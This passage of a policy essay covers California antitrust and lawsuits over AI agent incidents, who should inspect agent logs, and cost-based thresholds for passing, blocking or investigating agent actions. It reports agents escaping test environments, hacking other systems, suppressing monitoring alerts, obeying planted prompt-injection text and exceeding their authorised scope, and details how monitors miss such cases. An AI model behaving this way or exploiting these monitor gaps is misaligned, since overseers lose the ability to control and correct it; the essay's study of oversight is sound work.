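The change in pleading may matter more. Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, sums up the law as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". A complaint under California's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, now only has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible. It doesn't have to rule out that each firm acted independently. This standard applies to every conspiracy claim under the act, whether or not it involves software.

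Suppose the old standard lets six complaints proceed, five of them against real conspiracies, and the new one lets 40 proceed, 20 of them against real ones. If litigating each extra case costs $2 million, the 34 extra cases cost $68 million. If the courts decide every case correctly, they catch 15 more conspiracies, so the change is worthwhile if stopping a conspiracy saves consumers more than about $4.5 million.

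Courts won't decide every case correctly, and some innocent firms will settle to avoid the expense. AB 325 therefore allows more false positives than the federal standard, but most of them should be lawsuits the firm can still win, because the plaintiff has to prove the conspiracy at trial. A companion law, SB 763, made losing more expensive by raising the maximum criminal fine for a corporation to $6 million and adding civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

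It is uncertain whether federal courts will apply the new pleading rule (Morgan Lewis, 2026). If they don't, defendants that can move a case from state to federal court will keep the protection of the stricter standard.

### Investigating AI developers

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to declare the company's conduct a public nuisance and order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

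OpenAI announced the attack in July, so whether it happened is not in dispute. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack or whether the company broke the law. OpenAI's spokesperson said that every major AI company faces the same problem, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Part of the dispute is about access to records. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents they knew about. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

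If that is true, the attorney general can't tell how serious the 80 incidents were. He would also need to know how many tests OpenAI ran and how hard it looked, since a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. The complaint cites OpenAI's reports, including a finding that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Developers may publish less if prosecutors use their reports against them, unless the law also penalises them for not publishing.

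The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December relayed by Reuters. Both companies have disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, but nobody has established that either company broke the AI Act. Some lawyers argue that the act doesn't apply to such tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

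The US government instead asks for access to models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that provides this access up to 30 days in advance, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

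Checking models before release delays some safe ones (false positives) to prevent harm that a later lawsuit could not undo. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the government delays safe models or passes dangerous ones.

### Who should inspect the records

A court, a regulator or an independent auditor could examine an agent's log, rerun the agent and report what happened. These options differ in who pays, who sees the company's secrets and how much the examiner knows about AI.

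| Inspector | Cost | Secrecy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | High for each case, but only when someone sues | The judge can restrict access to trade secrets, but much of the case is public | Judges depend on experts, whom the two sides usually pay |
| Regulator | Permanent staff, whom taxpayers mostly fund | Officials can read records without publishing them | Staff learn from many companies, but AI companies can pay more |
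| Independent auditor | A fee or access that the company often provides | A contract sets what the auditor can see and publish | Often the best, though few firms have it |

Courts are too expensive for most individual disputes about agents. An expert might charge $20,000 to rerun the retailer's agent in a dispute over a $900 invoice. A presumption helps because it can settle a claim without any inspection. For larger claims, the EU's product liability rules let a court protect trade secrets and order a company to present evidence in an easily understood form. Clear presentation could matter as much as disclosure itself, since a family that received 70,000 raw log entries would hardly know more than before.

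Independent auditors can have the right skills but lack the power to set the terms of their reviews. OpenAI chose the period that METR could study, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report. An auditor that depends on a company's invitation also has a reason to avoid findings that would stop the company from inviting it again.

A regulator can hire auditors and give them its own legal powers. In its 2026 amendments, the European Union adopted this arrangement for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the AI Act. The office can appoint outside experts and auditors, enter business premises, copy records, and order a company to keep data, give access to its AI system and explain it. A company that resists faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

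These powers mainly cover systems built by the company that developed the underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If the retailer builds its refund agent on another company's model, a national authority generally oversees the agent instead. An order to keep data can't recover a log that a company has already deleted, so the general duty to keep logs still matters.

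The AI Office can recover the full cost of its work from a company that breaks the rules. Suppose it inspects 20 companies at $400,000 each, about what METR's investigation used in computing credits, and finds that two broke the rules. It can recover $800,000 of the $8 million, and the public pays the rest. This gives officials a reason to avoid inspecting companies on weak evidence, although it doesn't repay an innocent company for its legal fees and lost time.

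Secrecy rules limit how much an inspection can help other people, because the office may use what it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. If it found a log showing that a company's agent had deleted hundreds of families' photographs, it could fine the company for any breach of the act, but it could not simply give the log to the families for their lawsuits. The families would have to ask a court to order the company to disclose it.

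## Setting thresholds when investigation is cheap

If the only way to examine an agent's decision is to hire an expert for $20,000, an overseer has to pass or block most payments on the evidence it already has. Logs and replay can let it hold a payment and find out whether it is harmful before deciding. As investigation gets cheaper, the overseer has to guess less often.

### Pass, block or investigate

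Suppose the retailer's agent is about to pay a large supplier invoice. Paying a forged invoice costs the retailer $10,000 (C_FN), and blocking a genuine one costs $1,000 (C_FP) because the supplier halts deliveries. If p is the probability that the invoice is forged, then on average paying it costs p × $10,000 and blocking it costs (1 − p) × $1,000. Now suppose a clerk can investigate at a cost of k, for example by reading the log, rerunning the agent without a suspicious email and phoning the supplier, and always finds out whether the invoice is forged. The retailer then pays k whether or not the invoice is genuine, and makes no error.

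Investigating is cheaper than passing when k is less than p × C_FN. It is cheaper than blocking when k is less than (1 − p) × C_FP. The retailer should therefore investigate when

k / C_FN < p < 1 − k / C_FP.

At $50 an investigation, these limits are 0.5% and 95%.

| Probability that the invoice is forged | Cost of passing | Cost of blocking | Cost of investigating | Best choice without investigation | Best choice with it |
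|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $20 | $998 | $50 | Pass | Pass |
| 3% | $300 | $970 | $50 | Pass | Investigate |
| 40% | $4,000 | $600 | $50 | Block | Investigate |
| 98% | $9,800 | $20 | $50 | Block | Block |

Without an affordable investigation, the basic formula gives a threshold of 9.1%, and the retailer passes every invoice below it. Passing an invoice with an 8% chance of being forged loses $800 on average. The retailer accepts that loss much as a court leaves alone a practice that is probably harmless. If an investigation costs $50, the retailer no longer has to accept most of this risk. Investigating also protects honest suppliers, because the retailer would otherwise block every invoice in the 40% row, and six in ten of those are genuine.

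The limits move closer together as investigations become more expensive. They are 5% and 50% when an investigation costs $500, and they meet at 9.1% when it costs about $909. Above that price, the retailer should never investigate. In general, the limits meet when k equals C_FP × C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN).

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, advise doctors to withhold treatment when a disease is unlikely, treat without testing when it is very likely, and test in between. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, apply this rule to a program that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. Their illustrative figures give a missed warm day 100 times the weight of an expert's review, and a false alarm three times the weight. With those weights, the expert should review any day when the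 predicted probability that the river will be too warm is between 1% and 67%.

Kerber, Kretschmer and von Wangenheim (2008) extend the choice to several stages in *Optimal Sequential Investigation Rules in Competition Law*. At each stage, an authority allows a practice, prohibits it or examines one more criterion, such as the firm's market share. Like Beckner and Salop's rational court, the authority stops investigating when more information would cost more than it saves. They solve the problem backwards from the last stage, because a cheap early check may be worth making only for the later checks it leads to. The retailer could have a program compare bank details for a cent, and ask a clerk to phone the supplier only if the invoice still falls between the limits.

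When the limits are far apart, a rough probability is often good enough. A retailer that can't tell whether the chance of forgery is 3% or 30% should investigate either way. But it must distinguish 0.2% from 3%, and some methods of estimating probabilities are too coarse to do that. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) presents a system that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. One version asked a language model ten times whether the instruction was safe and counted the votes. The votes were often unanimous, so they could not separate fairly safe instructions from very safe ones. With two of six model configurations, this version never carried out a clear instruction.

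Derner's full system also collected graded scores of risk and ambiguity. On household instructions, the total penalty for its errors and questions was about half that of the best alternative. It carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions, though its true rate of carrying them out could be as high as about 2%. It needed eleven model responses for each decision instead of one.

### Investigations that make mistakes

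Few investigations are conclusive. Let s be the share of forged invoices that an investigation catches and f the share of genuine ones that it wrongly condemns. If the retailer acts on the result, investigating costs k + p × (1 − s) × C_FN + (1 − p) × f × C_FP. Comparing this with the costs of passing and blocking gives new limits:

(k + f × C_FP) / (s × C_FN + f × C_FP) < p < ((1 − f) × C_FP − k) / ((1 − f) × C_FP + (1 − s) × C_FN).

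| Forged invoices caught | Genuine invoices condemned | When to investigate at $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% to 95% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.1% to 46% |
| 70% | 10% | 2.1% to 22% |
| 50% | 20% | 4.8% to 13% |
| 30% | 25% | Never |

The upper limit falls fastest because clearing a forged invoice is so expensive. If an invoice has an 80% chance of being forged, blocking it costs $200 on average. The investigation in the second row would cost an average of $860: $50 for the work, $800 for missed forgeries and $10 for genuine invoices wrongly blocked.

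An investigation is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. If the investigation in the fourth row were free, its range would widen only slightly, to between 3.8% and 14%. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the same problem for tuberculosis, where doctors often rely on inaccurate tests. If a test costs nothing, the two limits of its range depend on how much a positive or negative result changes the odds of disease.

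Even experts with an agent's records disagree about what it was allowed to do. In *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), professional penetration testers, who attack clients' computer systems to find weaknesses, judged whether 4,897 actions by AI agents doing similar work stayed within the limits the client had set. 7.7% of the actions did not. The experts' agreement corresponded to an F1 score of 0.78. F1 is an average of precision and recall, so if the two were equal, one expert would miss about a fifth of the violations that another found. The best language model scored 0.66. Models that saw only a general policy, without the client's request, missed nearly all the violations.

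A reviewer can also be less accurate than the program whose doubtful cases she reviews. Yu and colleagues prove that sending a group of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if she is right more often than the program would have been on the same cases. In their river example, a reviewer had to be right more than 93% of the time to raise accuracy, so one who was right 90% of the time lowered it.

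### Different responses need different thresholds

The retailer can also pay the invoice and investigate afterwards. This avoids a delay, but the money may be gone. Suppose that a conclusive investigation takes $30 of a clerk's time and that holding the invoice meanwhile costs another $20. If the bank can recover 90% of a forged payment reported within a day, the cheapest policy is:

- below 0.33%, pay without investigating;
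- from 0.33% to 2%, pay and investigate the same day;
- from 2% to 95%, hold the invoice and investigate first;
- above 95%, block it.

If the bank can't recover anything, investigating afterwards doesn't reduce the loss on that invoice. That removes the middle option, so the retailer should start holding invoices at 0.5%. Irreversible actions therefore need a decision beforehand. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives the example of stolen data, which nobody can recall. A later investigation may still prevent the next theft.

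The retailer and its regulator have other responses too, each with its own cost when the agent did nothing wrong.

| Response | When it is justified | Cost if the action was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Always | Storage and some loss of privacy |
| Sample at random | For a fixed share of actions, whatever their score | An auditor's time |
| Replay | When the expected harm it could prevent or undo exceeds its price | Computing |
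| Pause | When the expected harm from acting now exceeds the cost of waiting | Delay |
| Block | When the action is too likely to be harmful to be worth investigating, or an investigation condemns it | Lost business |
| Penalise the deployer | When an investigation finds that the deployer probably broke a duty | Deployers who become too cautious or stop using agents |

Recording can't depend on suspicion, because nobody can go back and record a payment that looked innocent at the time.

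A penalty needs evidence about the deployer as well as the agent. Even if an invoice was certainly forged, the retailer may have taken every reasonable precaution. A regulator could presume that the retailer was careless if its agent paid a new bank account without a check, and let the retailer answer with its logs. Salop distinguishes two kinds of answer to a presumption. The retailer might undermine the presumption by proving that the check took place, which would leave it with no weight. Or the retailer might offer other evidence of care, such as replays in which the agent refuses similar forgeries, and the presumption would still carry some weight. The less reliable the replays are, the harder it should be to overcome the presumption with them.

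### Checking what the monitor passes

A retailer that investigates only suspicious invoices will learn about its monitor's false positives but not its false negatives. If the monitor gives a well-made forgery a 0.1% probability of fraud, the agent pays it and nobody investigates. The retailer may see few losses and conclude that the monitor works. If it retrains the monitor on the invoices it investigated, the new version will miss the same kinds of forgery.

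Random audits can find these cases because they don't depend on the monitor's score. Suppose the retailer audits 600 of the invoices that its monitor passed and finds no forgeries. It can then be 95% confident that less than 0.5% of such invoices are forged, the rate at which investigating starts to save money. At $50 each, the audits cost $30,000. If a program could do them for 50 cents each, they would cost $300, plus the cost of people checking some of its answers.

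Some groups of invoices can have a much higher forgery rate than the average of less than 0.5%. The retailer should audit a larger share of the invoices in the groups it worries about, and correct for this when it adds up the results. For example, it could audit half of the invoices from new suppliers and 4% of the rest. It would then count each forgery it found from a new supplier as two, and each forgery it found among the rest as 25.

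The audits also have to be unpredictable. If the retailer never audits invoices under $2,000, a fraudster who discovers this can send invoices for $1,900.

### Limited review capacity

The retailer's clerks may not have time to investigate every invoice between the limits. Starting with the most suspicious would waste much of their time. Blocking an invoice that is 90% likely to be forged costs $100 on average, so a $50 investigation saves a net $50. At 9%, the net saving is $850, because passing or blocking the invoice would cost at least $900 on average. Yu and colleagues prove that ranking cases by expected saving is the best way to use a fixed number of reviews, and that each extra review saves no more than the one before.

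If the clerks only have time for investigations that would save more than $250, the retailer should act as though each investigation cost $300. It should then pass invoices below 3% and block those above 70%. It could also hire another clerk, since each further investigation would save about five times its cost.

This ranking requires reliable probabilities, but many monitors only produce scores. An overseer can instead set a false positive budget, the largest share of acceptable actions it will allow the monitor to flag, and choose the monitor and threshold with the highest recall within that budget. If clerks can investigate 200 of every 10,000 invoices and nearly all invoices are genuine, the budget is about 2%. Pramod and colleagues recommend this approach because review capacity usually determines how many flags a deployer can handle. An overseer shouldn't use up the budget if the extra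 investigations would cost more than they save.

### Why a good average score is not enough

Developers often summarise a monitor's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag far too much.

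Suppose that 8% of acceptable actions score higher than every harmful action, and the other 92% score lower than all of them. The monitor then has a high AUROC, 0.92. But if the overseer can flag only 5% of acceptable actions, it has to set the threshold above every harmful action's score, so the monitor catches none of the harmful actions.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar result with activation monitors. These can need very little extra compute, because they use numbers that the agent's model has already calculated. Gao tested them on a small agent that had just read planted text telling it to do something harmful. The agent attempted each task ten times. The monitor with the best AUROC scored 0.92 on individual attempts. Gao set its threshold on separate tasks, aiming for false alarms on at most 5% of tasks. In the test, it raised no false alarms, but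 it also caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the planted text at least once.

Two other monitors in the experiment had thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of tasks, but they raised alarms on 18.7% and 20%. The test tasks seem to have differed from those used to set the thresholds. A retailer would have the same problem if it set a threshold using last year's invoices.

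Activation monitors can still be useful. In two other settings, combining one with a text-reading monitor caught 64% and 72% of the target cases while flagging less than 3% of the rest. Gao also found that one change to a monitor's training lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its recall at the 10% budget from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A buyer who chose by AUROC would have picked the worse monitor for that budget, although this is only an illustration because Gao made the comparison after seeing the test results.

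Gao calculates that an overseer also needs at least 59 independent acceptable cases to set a threshold and be 95% confident of staying within a 5% budget. Suppose the overseer sets the threshold at the highest score among the 59. This threshold is too low only if none of the 59 came from the highest-scoring 5% of acceptable cases, and the chance of that is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. In one of Gao's settings there were only 23 acceptable cases, so the procedure set no threshold, even though the monitor's AUROC was 0.87.

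Precision depends on the base rate, so it is even less likely to carry over from a test to real use. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on about 6,200 records of agents at work. In one part of the test, users split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and about half of the main records were harmful. One monitor caught 94% of the harmful records within a 10% false positive budget. About 90% of its flags are correct if half of the records are harmful, but less than 1% are if only one record in 1,000 is harmful, as might be true in real use. Pramod and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed false positive budget instead of precision.

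Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor raised its first flag. In one record, the agent agrees at message 25 to send an email that tricks employees into revealing their passwords, and it sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 is too late. They also count a flag before message 25 as a failure, since the agent has not yet done anything harmful. By this measure, the monitor that caught 94% of harmful records flagged at most 43% of them at the right time, and most of the mistimed flags were early.

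The harm an early flag does depends on how the overseer responds. Blocking an agent at message 1 would stop a lot of honest work, but the overseer could instead watch the agent more closely. If a flag only leads to closer attention, the 43% figure makes the monitor look worse than it is.

The overseer also has to decide whether to measure the false positive rate per call or per episode. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, set a monitor to flag 5% of an agent's harmless calls to its model. It flagged at least one call in 59% of the episodes in which the agent behaved properly throughout. These episodes had a median of 23 calls, and the figure would have been about 69% if the flags had been independent. The 5% rate is a fair measure of the workload if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but if a flag shuts the agent down, more than half of the honest episodes are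 stopped. An overseer that wants to stop no more than 5% of honest episodes has to set the threshold using the false positive rate per episode.

### Who should set the costs

Derner lets the robot's operator choose the cost of each error and calls these figures "a preference rather than an estimate". This makes sense if the operator bears all the costs, but a deployer often gains from letting its agent act alone while other people bear much of the harm. Caldwell and colleagues note that when a security agent exceeds its limits, a third party bears the consequences.

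Suppose the retailer's agent is about to send customer records to a contractor. Sending them to the wrong person would cost customers $10,000, but few would find out and sue, so the retailer expects to pay only $1,000. An investigation costs $50. The retailer would therefore investigate only if the chance of a mistake exceeded 5%. Counting the customers' losses lowers that threshold to 0.5%. If the chance of a mistake is 4%, not investigating saves the retailer $10 on average and costs its customers an average of $400.

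Someone who answers to the people at risk, such as a regulator or an insurer that has to pay victims in full, should therefore set C_FN. The deployer knows more about C_FP, but it has a reason to exaggerate the business it would lose. This is less of a problem when investigation is cheap. If the investigation is conclusive, the lower limit is k / C_FN, which does not depend on C_FP. Claiming that a blocked transfer would cost it $1 million would not reduce the number of transfers a retailer had to investigate.

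The retailer could still exaggerate k, for example by claiming that every delay is very expensive. An auditor can check a claim about delays more easily than one about lost business, because the log records how long investigations take.

A regulator may also choose C_FN badly. If it is blamed for disasters but not for delays, it will set C_FN too high, an incentive drug regulators also have. Publishing the figure would let deployers and the public dispute it.

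### How the four positions might object

People who favour tolerance could object that overseers know too little about the costs to use any formula. They might add, with Easterbrook, that false negatives often correct themselves. If half of the loss in the invoice example corrected itself, C_FN would fall to $5,000. Without an investigation, the threshold would rise from 9.1% to 16.7%, so the dispute over self-correction would matter a lot. With a $50 investigation, the lower limit would rise only from 0.5% to 1%.

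The case for tolerance remains strong where investigations are unreliable. If a replay can't distinguish a collusive pricing agent from a competitive one, investigating is pointless however little effort it takes, and the old threshold still applies.

The three-way rule can include bans, which supporters of stricter rules may prefer because a firm can't plan around a separate investigation of each action. Gal and Padilla argue that applying existing presumptions to markets run by algorithms increases false negatives more often than false positives. Kerber and colleagues treat outright prohibitions and safe harbours, such as exemptions for firms with small market shares, as special cases of their own rule. If 97% of pricing programs with a certain feature were collusive, and the costs were the same as for the invoices, an authority should prohibit the feature without investigating each program.

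The values of k, s and f depend on how many investigations the overseer orders. Suppose the clerks catch 90% of forgeries and condemn 5% of genuine invoices in a quiet month, but 70% and 10% in a busy one. The lower limit then rises from 1.1% to 2.1%, and the upper limit falls from 46% to 22%. A retailer that kept using the quiet month's limits would send its clerks too many invoices just when they were making the most mistakes. The retailer should measure the clerks' error rates regularly, for instance by planting forgeries, and adjust the limits.

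The strongest objection from people who want to stop agents before they do irreversible harm is that nobody can measure very small probabilities. If an action could destroy records worth $5 million, a $50 investigation is worthwhile when the probability of that harm is above one in 100,000. An overseer would have to audit about 300,000 passed actions, and find no harm in any of them, to be 95% confident that the average risk was below that limit. The overseer should take away the agent's permission to perform such actions or investigate every one, rather than rely on a monitor's score.
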